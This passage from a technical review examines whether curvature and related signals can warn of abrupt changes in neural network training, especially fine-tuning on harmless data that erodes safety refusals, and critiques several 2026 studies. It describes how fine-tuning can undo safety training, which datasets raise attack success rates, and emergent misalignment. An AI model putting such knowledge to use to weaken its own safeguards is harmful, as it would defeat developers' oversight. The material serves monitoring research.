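This has the same form as the second-order example. The curvature at w = 0 is 2(γ − 1), which shrinks to zero as γ falls to 1, and the network then starts to learn. With one more layer the output is w³:

½(1 − w³)² + 1.5γw² = ½ + 1.5γw² − w³ + ½w⁶

The curvature at w = 0 is now 3γ, which is positive for any penalty γ > 0. At γ ≈ 0.40, a second valley at w ≈ 0.79 becomes deeper than the one at zero, so the best solution jumps to it. The valley at zero has barely flattened by then, and its curvature is still about 1.2.

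This result doesn't necessarily count against early warning in language models, even though they have dozens of layers. It describes how the best solution changes with the penalty, not how the weights move during a run. Fine-tuning also starts from a trained network, far from w = 0.

A sudden change during training may not involve a stable state. *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner, 2025) traces transitions to saddle points, where the slope of the loss is zero but the loss falls in some direction. A small displacement along that direction grows exponentially. If it starts at 0.001 and grows at a rate of 0.1 per step, it reaches 0.1 at step 46 and 1 at step 69, so 90% of the movement happens in the last third of the time. Recovery time gives no warning here because the displacement never recovers. The displacement itself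 would be a good signal if the developer knew which direction to measure, because its logarithm rises in a straight line from the start.

Hennick and Corlouer instead describe a second-order change in training as a model drifting across a broad flat region until small movements reinforce each other and the region narrows around it. The curvature rises in this account, so recovery would get faster as the change approached.

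### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which is Bayesian, gives the free energy a precise meaning. As *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* sets out, the theory starts with a true distribution, a model with adjustable weights, a prior over those weights and n independent samples. After seeing the samples, a Bayesian learner spreads probability over all settings of the weights rather than choosing one. The theory compares how much probability different regions of these settings receive.

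A region does well if its loss is low and if many of its weight settings achieve nearly that loss. The local learning coefficient λ measures the second property. Take a point with the lowest loss in its neighbourhood, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, leaving aside logarithmic factors,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

If the loss around the point is w², the interval where it stays below ε has a width of 2ε^(1/2), so λ, the exponent of ε, is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first interval by a factor of 100 but the second by a factor of only 10. A smaller λ therefore means that the low-loss region shrinks more slowly as ε falls, which leaves the weights more room to change when ε is small. If the loss rises quadratically in all d directions, λ is d/2, but neural networks have many directions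 along which the loss hardly changes, so their λ can be much lower.

Each weight setting gets a probability in proportion to e^(−nL), where L is its average loss per sample, so only settings within about 1/n of the lowest loss count for much. Their volume is about n^(−λ). The region's total weight is roughly e^(−nL)·n^(−λ), and its free energy is minus the logarithm of that:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Plummer (2025), in *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*, treats this role of the coefficient as well understood. (He calls it the real log canonical threshold, its name in algebraic geometry.)

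The two terms grow at different speeds, which can produce an abrupt change. Suppose that region B has a loss 0.01 lower than region A, but a λ that is 5 higher. Then

F(A) − F(B) = 0.01n − 5 log n

At n = 1,000 the difference is −24.5, and the odds overwhelmingly favour the simpler region A. At n = 10,000 it is +54, and they favour B. The regions are equally favoured when n/log n = 500, at about 4,170 samples. The odds shift quickly, from about 4 to 1 for A at 4,000 samples to about 8 to 1 for B at 4,400. The switch is also first-order, since neither region has to flatten for the other to overtake it. A developer could predict the crossover from both losses and both coefficients, but would have to know about region B beforehand.

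This result describes the effect of increasing the sample size, not of taking more optimiser steps. Betley and colleagues' insecure-code dataset has 6,000 examples throughout training, so n stays fixed. The formula compares a learner that has seen 4,000 examples with another that has seen 4,400, each given unlimited time to explore the weights. An optimiser follows a single path and may never reach the region with the lower free energy. Researchers estimate λ from checkpoints during training, and it can usefully describe where the weights are. But a change in the estimate between steps 50 and 100 is not the Bayesian crossover, and the theory does not predict when behaviour will change.

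### Where training departs from the physics

Critical slowing down assumes a steady pull and steady noise. Developers usually change the learning rate η during a run, which alters both. In plain gradient descent, a small displacement δ from the bottom of a valley with curvature r changes at each step to

δ(next) = (1 − ηr)δ

If the valley's curvature r is 10 and the learning rate η is 0.01, a displacement shrinks by 10% per step. If η falls to 0.001, as it might towards the end of a training schedule, the displacement shrinks by only 1% per step. The autocorrelation between steps rises from 0.90 to 0.99, which looks like critical slowing down although the valley has not changed. The variance falls about tenfold, because smaller steps add less noise. A real loss of stability would raise both autocorrelation and variance, so a developer who tracks both could rule out this false alarm.

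The formula also allows a loss of stability that the smooth theory lacks. If the curvature rises until ηr is close to 2, then 1 − ηr is close to −1, and the weights jump from one side of the valley to the other, getting only slightly closer to the bottom with each step. Recovery slows because the valley has become too steep for the step size. Depending on the learning rate, rising curvature can therefore be as much of a warning as falling curvature.

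Reliable warning also depends on how fast outside conditions change. Clarke et al. (2026) modelled a fold in a system of many connected places. When the connections were strong, measurements over time gave reliable warning only if outside conditions changed slowly compared with the system's own timescale. A learning rate that climbs from zero to its maximum in the first few steps could easily be changing too fast for such a warning.

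*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* shows how much training settings can change a lead time. In small models trained on an artificial language, an attention head that looks at the previous token forms before the ability to continue repeated sequences. Halving the learning rate made the gap between the two 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The relative timing was fairly stable. Across 80 runs, the alarm based on this head typically came 84% of the way to the ability's appearance. A forecast range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step contained that appearance in all five test runs at a new learning rate. A lead time expressed as a fraction of the run so far may therefore transfer to new settings better than one expressed in steps, at least for an ability whose earlier sign is already known.

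Momentum, which carries part of each weight update over into the next, can hide slowing down in the recovery time. With the common setting of 0.9, a displacement oscillates and shrinks by about 5% per step for any value of ηr between roughly 0.003 and 3.8. The curvature could therefore fall a hundredfold, taking ηr from 1 to 0.01, without displacements lasting any longer. The oscillations would become slower, which would still give some evidence of the change.

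The most basic difficulty is that V = D/r describes a system that has stayed near a stable point for several recovery times, and a fine-tuning run rarely has. If displacements shrink by 1% per step, the variance has reached only about 55% of D/r after 40 steps, and at 0.1% per step only 8%. The weights are also moving steadily during those steps to fit the new data, which by itself produces high autocorrelation. Longer training may not solve this. Chaudhari and Soatto argued in 2018 that the noise in stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training on small random batches, can keep the weights moving in loops instead of settling.

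A developer can avoid some of these problems by measuring recovery directly, which nobody can do with a climate. The developer would copy a checkpoint, nudge the copy's weights slightly, train both on the same batches in the same order, and record how fast the gap between them shrinks. Comparing the two cancels out most of the batch noise and shared drift, and repeating the test at later checkpoints would show whether recovery is slowing. The result still depends on the direction of the nudge, because a random nudge is spread over millions of directions and would mostly measure recovery in ones that don't matter.

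## Theory and first tests: how curvature can carry fine-tuning into unsafe regions

Critical slowing down applies to weights that stay near a stable point, whereas fine-tuning keeps moving them away from where they started. A theory published in February 2026 does not require a stable point. It follows the weights from the first training step and sets out three requirements, together called the Alignment Instability Condition, under which a path that begins in a harmless direction bends into one where safety is fragile. The theory predicts that harm grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies the harm by 16. It also suggests using the distance the weights have moved in the fragile directions as a warning signal.

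### Which directions are costly

The theory scores a skill, such as refusing dangerous requests, by the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers. Call this score u. The theory assumes that the starting model is already ideal, with exactly the right probability for every answer, so fine-tuning can only lower u. For a small weight change δ, the harm is

u(start) − u(now) ≈ ½δᵀFδ

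where F is the Fisher information matrix computed on safety prompts. F therefore works like a price list for moving the weights in each direction.

Moving the weights in most directions probably changes F very little. Suppose that a model has a billion weights and that F has a curvature of 100 in ten directions and zero in all the others. A step of length 1 along one of the ten changes F by 50. A step of the same length in a random direction changes F by only 0.0000005 on average, because nearly all of it lies in directions with zero curvature. If fine-tuning moved the weights at random, the model would hardly become less safe.

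Experiments contradict this picture. When researchers trained Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instructions, refusals dropped sharply within five gradient steps. Other researchers found that changing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while changing a random 3% had almost no effect. Fine-tuning follows the gradient, so its direction is far from random.

### How the path bends

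Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and H its Hessian. With very small steps, the weights move at a velocity of −g, where time t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. As they move, the gradient itself changes, which gives the path an acceleration of Hg. For short times, the total movement is

δ(t) ≈ −tg + ½t²Hg

The term −tg gives a straight path in the initial downhill direction, and ½t²Hg bends that path. Hg can point into a fragile direction even when g does not.

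The Alignment Instability Condition makes this precise. Let P be the projection that keeps only the part of a vector lying in the fragile directions. Low-rank sensitivity requires F to have a few directions with a curvature of at least λ each, while the curvatures of all the rest add up to no more than a small number ε. Initial orthogonality requires the gradient to start almost outside the fragile directions, with ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε. Curvature coupling requires the bend to point into them:

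‖F^(1/2)·P·Hg‖ ≥ γ

The factor F^(1/2) weights each direction by its cost.

A model with two weights shows the mechanism. Weight x controls the new skill and weight y controls safety, with a Fisher curvature of 0.2. Near the start, let the fine-tuning loss be

L = −x − 0.02xy

At x = y = 0, the slope in y is zero, so training increases only x. Once x has grown, the slope in y is −0.02x, so training increases y too. This gives x ≈ t and y ≈ 0.01t², and the harm is ½ × 0.2 × y², or about 0.00001t⁴.

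| Time t | Skill movement x | Safety movement y | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 0.0004 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 4 | 1.6 |

Each doubling of the training time multiplies y by 4 and the harm by 16. Movement in y could therefore provide early warning, because y reaches a given fraction of its final value before the harm does. In a 200-step run with a constant learning rate, y reaches a tenth of its final value at step 63, and the harm does so at step 112. A monitor that can detect y at that level gives 49 steps of warning before the harm reaches a tenth of its final value.

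The result depends on the training schedule. If the learning rate climbs steadily from zero, time in the formula grows with the square of the step count, so the harm grows with the eighth power of the step count, and doubling the steps multiplies it by 256. The formula describes plain gradient descent, but common optimisers such as Adam take a different path.

The researchers recommend monitoring the projection onto the fragile directions during training, but they report no test of it as an alarm. A developer might not need F for this. According to the theory, the movement weighted by F is the square root of twice the harm, where harm is the divergence between the starting and current models' answer probabilities. Running both models on the same safety prompts gives that divergence directly. This would be a finer behavioural test rather than a geometric signal, but the square root of the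 divergence should still grow with t².

### What the proof supports

The proof has two steps. One bounds the harm from below by half the square of the cost-weighted movement, minus an error. The other bounds that movement from below:

movement ≥ (γ/2)t² − εt − (a remainder proportional to t³)

Combining the main terms gives a harm of at least γ²t⁴/8. But the researchers state the final law as proportional to λγ²t⁴, which counts the curvature twice, because γ already contains F. In the two-weight example, γ is √0.2 × 0.02, or about 0.0089, and γ²/8 is exactly the 0.00001 found above. Multiplying by λ = 0.2 would give a fifth of the correct harm. The proof in their appendix ends without the λ, so the mistake seems to be in the stated law. The extra λ doesn't affect the power of t, but it would distort comparisons between models with different curvatures.

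The movement bound is positive only after t passes about 2ε/γ. With γ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, it guarantees nothing until t = 10, and the remainder must still be small by then. If the remainder is 0.0002t³, the bound is never positive.

The error in the harm formula is a more serious problem. It is proportional to the cube of the total movement, and because the weights mostly move in the task direction, it grows as t³. The proof subtracts this error from a harm term that grows as t⁴, and for small t the error is larger. In the example, the guaranteed harm is 0.00001t⁴. If the error could be as large as 0.0001t³, the guarantee would begin only at t = 10. The argument needs a stretch of training long enough for the t⁴ term to exceed the error and short enough for the approximations to hold, and the three requirements don't ensure that one exists.

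The fourth power would reappear if the task direction initially had exactly no effect on the safety answers. Their log-probabilities would then change in proportion to t², and the divergence depends on the square of that change. However, the amount of harm would also depend on how the answer probabilities curve along the task direction itself. The coupling γ leaves out this effect, which could add to the harm or cancel some of it.

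The fragile directions also rotate as the weights move. The appendix accounts for this by subtracting another term, ρt², which grows as fast as the movement it corrects. The guarantee therefore holds only if γ > 2ρ, but the researchers require only γ > ρ.

The assumption of an ideal starting model matters because it makes the slope of u zero at the start. Real models fall short of this ideal. Mistral-7B-Instruct, for instance, complied with 23.6% of malicious requests before Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it. If u has a slope of just 0.001 along the task direction, that slope alone changes safety by 0.0025 by t = 2.5. This is about six times the harm in the table, and it could be an improvement. The researchers offer a weaker assumption, that the harm of any small weight change is at least ½δᵀFδ minus a cubic error. But any model where u has a nonzero slope violates this too, since a small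 enough step up the slope makes the model safer.

They describe the damage as inevitable once the condition holds, but they did not measure the coupling γ in any model because they think second-order calculations take too much compute. The calculation may take less than they think. A developer can estimate Hg by computing the gradient at the start and again after a tiny step along g, then dividing the difference by the step size. The cost-weighted length of Hg can then be calculated from its dot product with the gradient of each safety example. With 100 safety examples, the estimate requires roughly a hundred extra gradients.

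### The Overlap Score

The experiments test two other parts of the theory. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven datasets, once with LoRA and once by updating all the weights. Three datasets were benign: dialogue summaries, general instructions and school mathematics. Three more looked fairly harmless but were chosen to cause damage: risky financial advice, bad medical advice, and instructions that an earlier study had selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful examples. The seventh dataset contained openly harmful requests with compliant answers. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each fine-tuned model's answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful.

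| Training data | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Random instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Selected instructions | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
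| Harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

The Overlap Score estimates how much of a finished weight change lies in the fragile directions. For each weight matrix, the researchers compressed the change into a list v of 4,096 numbers by random projection and computed

Overlap Score = vᵀFv

They built F from gradients on 100 safe answers, in the same compressed space. The score is the theory's harm formula without the factor of ½.

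Under full fine-tuning, the harmful answers and both kinds of bad advice scored clearly higher than the benign datasets. The selected instructions' score didn't stand out, even though they raised harmfulness to about 3.7 in both models. The researchers attribute this to noise in the random projection or the variety of the instructions. The score also seems to fail for school mathematics on Qwen. The researchers class this dataset as benign and report low overlap for the benign datasets, but it raised harmfulness to 3.42, much closer to the bad advice than to the dialogue summaries. On Qwen, the score may therefore match a dataset's label better than it matches the harm caused by training on it.

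With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness. The researchers suspect that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which would make an F computed before training less relevant. This limits the score's use, because many developers and most of the monitoring experiments use LoRA.

The score also grows with the square of the distance moved. A dataset that pushes the weights twice as far in the same direction gets four times the score, so two datasets' scores can differ because of direction, distance or both. Dividing by the squared length of the weight change would remove the effect of distance.

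The other test checked whether F is concentrated in a few directions. Its eigenvalues, the curvatures along its main directions, fell steeply in every layer. But if each safe answer contributes one gradient, 100 answers can produce at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues out of 4,096 in any model. The steep fall within those 100 is therefore better evidence of concentration than the zeros are, and repeating the calculation with several thousand answers would be a stronger test.

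Neither test shows that the Overlap Score can forecast. It needs the finished weight change, so it can rank models before anyone tests their behaviour, but only after training. A developer could test forecasting by applying the formula to the weight change at step 50 and comparing the score with the behaviour at step 200, but the reported tests don't include this comparison.

They also don't test the fourth-power law, which would require measuring harm at several points within one run. At a constant learning rate, the divergence on safety prompts should grow 16-fold between steps 10 and 20 if the law holds. If the gradient overlaps with the fragile directions from the start, the theory predicts movement proportional to t and harm proportional to t², so the divergence should grow only fourfold. Researchers could distinguish these two outcomes even with noisy measurements.

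Existing data from later in training don't fit a fourth power. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on database code, its attack success rate rose by 27 percentage points in five epochs and by 35 in ten. Doubling the training time multiplied the rise by 1.3, whereas a fourth power would have multiplied it by 16. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the theory covers only the beginning of training and measures harm by log-probability rather than by a rate that can't exceed 100%. If the fourth power holds at all in that run, it holds only during some part of the first five epochs.

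### When tasks overlap from the start

A narrow change can spread without curvature. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues study models in which the training examples and other inputs depend on the same weight directions from the first step. They call the resulting change on other inputs "fine-tuning spillover".

Suppose a model has two weights, and its output is the sum of each weight times the matching input. A developer wants the output for the input (1, 1) to rise by 1. The smallest change that achieves this adds 0.5 to each weight. This also raises the output for (1, 0) by 0.5, even though that input was never in the training data. The output for (1, −1) stays the same.

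For larger models, Awasthi and colleagues assume lazy training, in which the weights move so little that the gradients of the outputs hardly change. Gradient descent then moves the weights almost entirely within the fine-tuning tangent space, the set of directions built from those gradients at the training examples. Let K be a matrix for which vᵀKv is the average squared change in the other outputs when the weights move one unit along v. It does the same job here as F does in the instability theory. The tangent-space overlap, γ_ov, is the smallest root-mean-square change that any unit move within the tangent space causes. Their theorem states that

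spillover ≥ c·(γ_ov·r/σ)²

where r is the initial error on the training examples, σ is the most that a unit move can change the outputs on them, and c is a constant.

In a linear model, the weights have to move at least r/σ to remove an error of r, and each unit of that movement changes the other outputs by at least γ_ov. With r = 2, σ = 4 and γ_ov = 0.6, the weights move at least 0.5 and the other outputs change by at least 0.3 on average. Most of the proof shows that a nonlinear model behaves enough like a linear one for this argument to hold.

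Awasthi and colleagues point out that the guarantee weakens as the training set grows, because γ_ov depends on the direction with the least effect on other outputs. With 6,000 training examples, a single direction that doesn't affect the other outputs is enough to make γ_ov zero. The theorem also assumes squared error rather than the log-probability loss of language models, and requires training to fit the examples completely. Spillover means any change in the outputs, so a large value could equally come from a change in writing style.

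Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with a linear model and a small network containing one attention layer. After pre-training the models on two populations of inputs, they changed the labels of 32 examples from one population, fine-tuned on these examples, and measured how much the outputs changed on the other population. They repeated each condition 40 times. The more directions the two populations shared, the more these outputs changed.

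They also tested whether distance from the training examples protects an input from spillover. In these experiments, both populations had the same average, but one had up to 80 times the variance, so its members lay much further from the training examples. Spillover increased with that distance. Some of this increase is expected because a linear model's output change grows in proportion to the input, so 80 times the variance gives 80 times the squared change. The result still shows that distance alone offers no protection. Li, Dai and colleagues found that prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers, but they measured distance in a language model's internal activations rather than between raw inputs, so the two results don't conflict.

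The most useful result for monitoring is that spillover remained large wherever the overlap was large, even when a penalty held the weights close to their starting values and greatly reduced their total movement. An alarm based on how far the weights have moved could therefore miss changes in behaviour on other inputs. The overlap depends only on the starting model, the training inputs and those other inputs, so a developer could in principle estimate it before training. The estimate might show which behaviours are at risk, but not at which training step they would change. Awasthi and colleagues have not tested this on a language model.

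### Drift towards a known danger direction

In actual fine-tuning on harmless data, the weights seem to move towards unsafe regions early. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked this movement in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They used LoRA to fine-tune each model for ten epochs on 5,000 examples from one of two ordinary instruction datasets, Dolly or Alpaca.

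They first needed a direction to measure against. They fine-tuned a copy of each model on 3,000 unsafe examples and took the difference V between its weights and the original ones as the danger direction, repeating this with a second unsafe dataset. They built a safety direction in a similar way, by training on people's preferences for safer answers. Moving the weights along a danger direction steadily lowered safety, and moving them along the safety direction raised it. At each step of a normal run, the drift is then

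drift(t) = (θ(t) − θ(0))·V/‖V‖

When Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on Dolly, the drift rose from 0 to 6 while a safety score, computed by a separate rating model, fell from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score fell from 4 to below 1. An alarm set at a drift of 6 would have fired before at least three-quarters of the decline. It would still partly have detected a decline already under way, because the score had dropped by about a fifth.

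The shape of these curves doesn't match the instability theory well. Under that theory, movement into fragile directions should start slowly and accelerate, but Wang and colleagues found that drift was fast at first and slowed later. This looks more like overlap with the fragile directions from the start, although the optimiser and learning-rate schedule could also shape the curve. Harm also grew faster than the square of the drift. Qwen3-8B started with a safety score of 5. After training on 3,000 Alpaca examples, its drift was about 8 and its score was 3.8. With 50,000 examples, the drift was 12 and the score was −0.3. The drift was 1.5 times as large, but the decline in score was more than four times as large, compared with 2.25 times if harm grew with the square of the drift. This comparison is rough because the safety score is not a log-probability.

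In all six combinations of model and dataset, drift towards danger increased and safety declined. Because no run stayed safe, nobody can estimate from these runs how often an alarm based on drift would be false. Movement along the safety direction stayed near zero, which suggests that the weights were not just moving further in every direction. But the danger directions came from supervised fine-tuning, like the runs themselves, while the safety direction came from preference training, so some of the drift may reflect the shared training method. A direction from supervised fine-tuning on safe answers would be a better control.

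Measuring drift along a single direction might also miss some of the harm. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues took the difference between the weights of a safe model and an unsafe one, and found that moving the weights at right angles to it quickly damaged safety. They describe the safe region as a narrow basin. A model could leave this basin while drifting only a little along the measured direction.

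Wang and colleagues also used the directions to score individual training examples before a run. They compute the weight change that one gradient step on the example would cause, rescale it separately for each weight matrix, and subtract its projection onto the safety direction from its projection onto the danger direction. To test the scores, they ranked the examples by risk, took five groups of 1,000 from highest to lowest, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. These were the attack success rates on one set of harmful questions with one of the two danger directions:

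| Model and data | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Dolly | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 30.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The rates fell at every step down the ranking in 10 of 12 settings, counting both danger directions. The advantage over simpler methods is smaller than this suggests. The average gap between the highest and lowest groups was 49.9 percentage points, compared with 43.8 for asking a rating model how safe each example is. With the weaker of the two danger directions, the gap was 44.5 points. But the rating model was much worse at ordering the groups in between, and got the full order right in only one of six settings.

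Scores from one model also worked for others. Training Qwen on groups ranked with Llama gave attack success rates from 42.6% down to 1.6%, and scores from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen correctly ordered the groups for a version four times as large. Scores computed with LoRA also ranked the groups correctly for full fine-tuning, though the rates ranged only from 10.7% to 2.6%.

The method first requires completing both a harmful and a safe fine-tuning run, then finding a set of weights at which small changes strongly affect safety. Computing the scores at less sensitive weights cut the highest-scoring group's attack success rate from 71.3% to 38.4%. The scores can help a developer remove risky examples before training, but they don't predict the step at which safety will collapse.

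### Curvature when later training erases a behaviour

The most direct measurements of curvature come from models that lose what fine-tuning taught them. This loss matters for safety because safety training is often a form of fine-tuning. According to *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (Poppi and Lukas, 2026), later training on harmless data can partly undo safety training and can also restore abilities that developers had tried to remove.

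*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, reports experiments on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights. The researchers fine-tuned it on mixtures of narrow data and ordinary pre-training text, varying the share of narrow data, which they call concentration. They then continued training on pre-training text alone and split the change in the narrow-data loss at each step into a slope term, gᵀδ, and a curvature term, ½δᵀHδ. Here g and H are the gradient and Hessian of that loss, and δ is the change in the weights at that step. When gᵀδ is zero, a monitor that compares gradients detects no conflict between the two kinds of data, but curvature can still raise the loss. For example, a step of length 0.01 along a direction with a curvature of 400 raises it by 0.02, and fifty such increases add up to 1.

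The curvature term became more important as concentration increased, and the loss was sharper along the direction in which later training moved the weights. Purer fine-tuning data therefore made the new behaviour easier to erase, even without conflicting gradients. This supports the instability theory's claim that a small move in a sharp direction does a lot of damage. It doesn't test the claim that produces the fourth power, which is that the curvature of the new task's loss steers the weights into such directions. The model is also about 24 times smaller than the smallest one in the Overlap Score experiments.

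If sharpness causes forgetting, flatter models should forget less. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) report this result in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. Because they changed sharpness deliberately, their result is stronger evidence that it causes forgetting than observing that the two rise together. They argue that developers should choose pre-training settings for how well the model holds up under later modification, not just for its initial loss.

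It is unclear whether curvature measured before fine-tuning remains valid at later checkpoints. The rotation term in the instability theory allows the fragile directions to change during a run, and the failure of the Overlap Score under LoRA may be a sign that they do. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, found the geometry to be more stable. Their repair method uses geometry that a model shares with its fine-tuned version to make harmful answers less likely while preserving performance on the new task, and it reduced harmful responses in several model families. If that stability holds, a developer could compute F once and reuse it to monitor every checkpoint.

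## Small-model experiments: a curvature signal before delayed generalisation

The most thorough tests of curvature as an early warning use small networks that learn an artificial task. Researchers train these networks from scratch instead of fine-tuning them, and the abrupt change they study is an improvement. A network first memorises its training examples but fails on new ones, often for thousands of steps, and then fairly suddenly starts getting the new ones right too. Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 and called it grokking. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines it by the long delay between fitting the training data and generalising, not by the final accuracy.

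Modular addition is the standard example of delayed generalisation. The network takes two numbers from 0 to 96 and outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by 97, so 90 and 10 give 3. There are 9,409 possible pairs, and training uses half of them. A network that has only memorised those answers can only guess at the other half, while one that has learned the rule gets nearly all of them right.

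Grokking is much easier to study than emergent misalignment. Its onset is a rise in accuracy on unseen examples, which can be measured without a judge model, and the experiments are small enough to repeat dozens of times on one computer. Grokking never occurs on some tasks, so researchers can also count false alarms. Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code fine-tuning runs offer a loose parallel, since misalignment mostly appeared once the model had nearly learned its task.

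Theory doesn't settle whether grokking should give early warning. Researchers have described it both as a phase transition and as a slow relaxation like that of glass. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) concludes that a long delay followed by a sharp reorganisation doesn't establish any particular type of transition.

### The commutator defect

The signal with the most evidence is the commutator defect. It measures how far two training steps end apart when their order is swapped. Take two small batches of training data, A and B, with gradients g_A and g_B. Training on A first and then B takes the weights to

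θ(AB) = θ − ηg_A(θ) − ηg_B(θ − ηg_A(θ))

Swapping the batches gives θ(BA), and the defect is

D = ‖θ(AB) − θ(BA)‖ / (‖ηg_A‖·‖ηg_B‖)

In a simple example, a model has two weights, x and y, which both start at zero, and the step size is 0.1. The loss on batch A is −x and the loss on batch B is −y − 2xy. Training on A first moves x to 0.1. The slope of B's loss in y is then −1.2, so training on B moves y to 0.12. In the opposite order, training on B moves y to 0.1, and training on A then moves x to 0.1. The two end points are 0.02 apart. Each first step has a length of 0.1, so the defect is D = 0.02/(0.1 × 0.1) = 2, which is the coefficient of the curved term 2xy. Without that term, the order would make no difference and the defect would be zero.

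For small steps, the general formula is

D ≈ ‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖ / (‖g_A‖·‖g_B‖)

where H_A and H_B are the Hessians of the two batches' losses. This allows a developer to probe curvature without computing a Hessian, but the defect is not a pure measure of curvature. If both batches have the same loss, it is zero however sharp the curvature is. It also rises when the gradients shrink. In the example, cutting the two starting slopes from 1 to 0.05 while leaving 2xy alone raises the defect from 2 to 40.

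This could matter in grokking, because a network that has memorised its training data may have very small gradients. Its curvature may shrink as well, so the effect on the defect is hard to predict. Plotting the gradient lengths next to the defect would show how much of a rise in the defect comes from the gradients and how much from the curvature.

### Leads in three kinds of task

In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained small transformers on six arithmetic operations modulo 97. The models grokked addition, subtraction, multiplication and a² + b², but never a² + ab + b² or a³ + ab. At each measurement, Xu took the median defect over nine pairs of batches. The alarm fires when this median exceeds both 20 and ten times its baseline, which is the median of the first three measurements.

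At the standard learning rate of 0.001, the alarm fired 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90% in all 12 runs of the four grokking operations, with a mean lead of 1,117 steps. Xu then repeated the experiment at learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.01.

A second paper, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026), applies the same alarm to two other tasks. In SCAN, a network turns commands into actions, such as "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. In the Dyck task, it predicts how many brackets are still open at each point in a sequence. Grokking here means at least 98% test accuracy in three consecutive evaluations.

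| Task | Weights in model | Training examples | Runs in fit | Fitted exponent | Lead as share of run, slowest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic | 290,000 | 4,704 | 43 | 1.27 | 95% |
| SCAN | 1.5 million | 2,048 | 11 | 1.18 | 97% |
| Dyck | 150,000 | 50 | 14 | 1.13 | 96% |

Of 13 SCAN runs, 12 grokked. The alarm fired before grokking in 11 of those 12 and never fired in the other. Of 16 Dyck runs, 15 grokked. The table of individual runs shows that the alarm fired before grokking in all 15, although the text and the fit include only 14.

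The exponents come from power laws that relate the lead to T, the step at which the network groks. For the two later tasks they are

SCAN: lead = 0.149·T^1.18

Dyck: lead = 0.239·T^1.13

An exponent above 1 means the lead time grows faster than the length of the run. Xu argues that the alarm is therefore most useful in slow training, where waiting uses the most compute, and that grokking follows the alarm within a predictable window.

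### Whether the alarm forecasts grokking

The first paper is more cautious about this than the second. In the two arithmetic operations that never grokked, the defect still rose to 30–50 times its baseline, well past the tenfold rise the alarm requires. It also grew in runs without weight decay (a steady pull on all weights towards zero), most of which failed to generalise. Xu concludes that the defect shows the loss landscape is reorganising, but not whether grokking will follow.

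In the operations that grokked, the defect eventually reached at least 513 times its baseline, so a threshold of 100 times would have separated them from the operations that did not. But Xu notes that the two groups' curves overlap early in training, and the defect would also take longer to cross a higher threshold. The useful test would be to fix the threshold in advance and measure, on new operations, how long before generalisation the defect crosses it.

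The second paper reports no false positives in six control runs, but this means that none of the controls grokked, not that the alarm stayed silent in them.

The signal may also miss many cases of grokking. The arithmetic experiments covered four operations, six learning rates and three random seeds, so 72 runs should have grokked, but only 43 had a detectable onset and were included in the fit. Most of the other 29 probably used high learning rates, where the defect peaked at only about 20 to 60 and grokking took a few hundred steps.

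All 12 SCAN runs and all 15 Dyck runs that grokked did so after step 1,000. An alarm that fires at step 1,000 would therefore have preceded grokking in all of them, including the SCAN run that the defect missed. In arithmetic, Xu treats the network as having memorised its training data by step 500. In one addition run, the defect rose sharply at step 2,000 and grokking came at step 3,100, so an alarm for completed memorisation would have given much more notice than the defect did.

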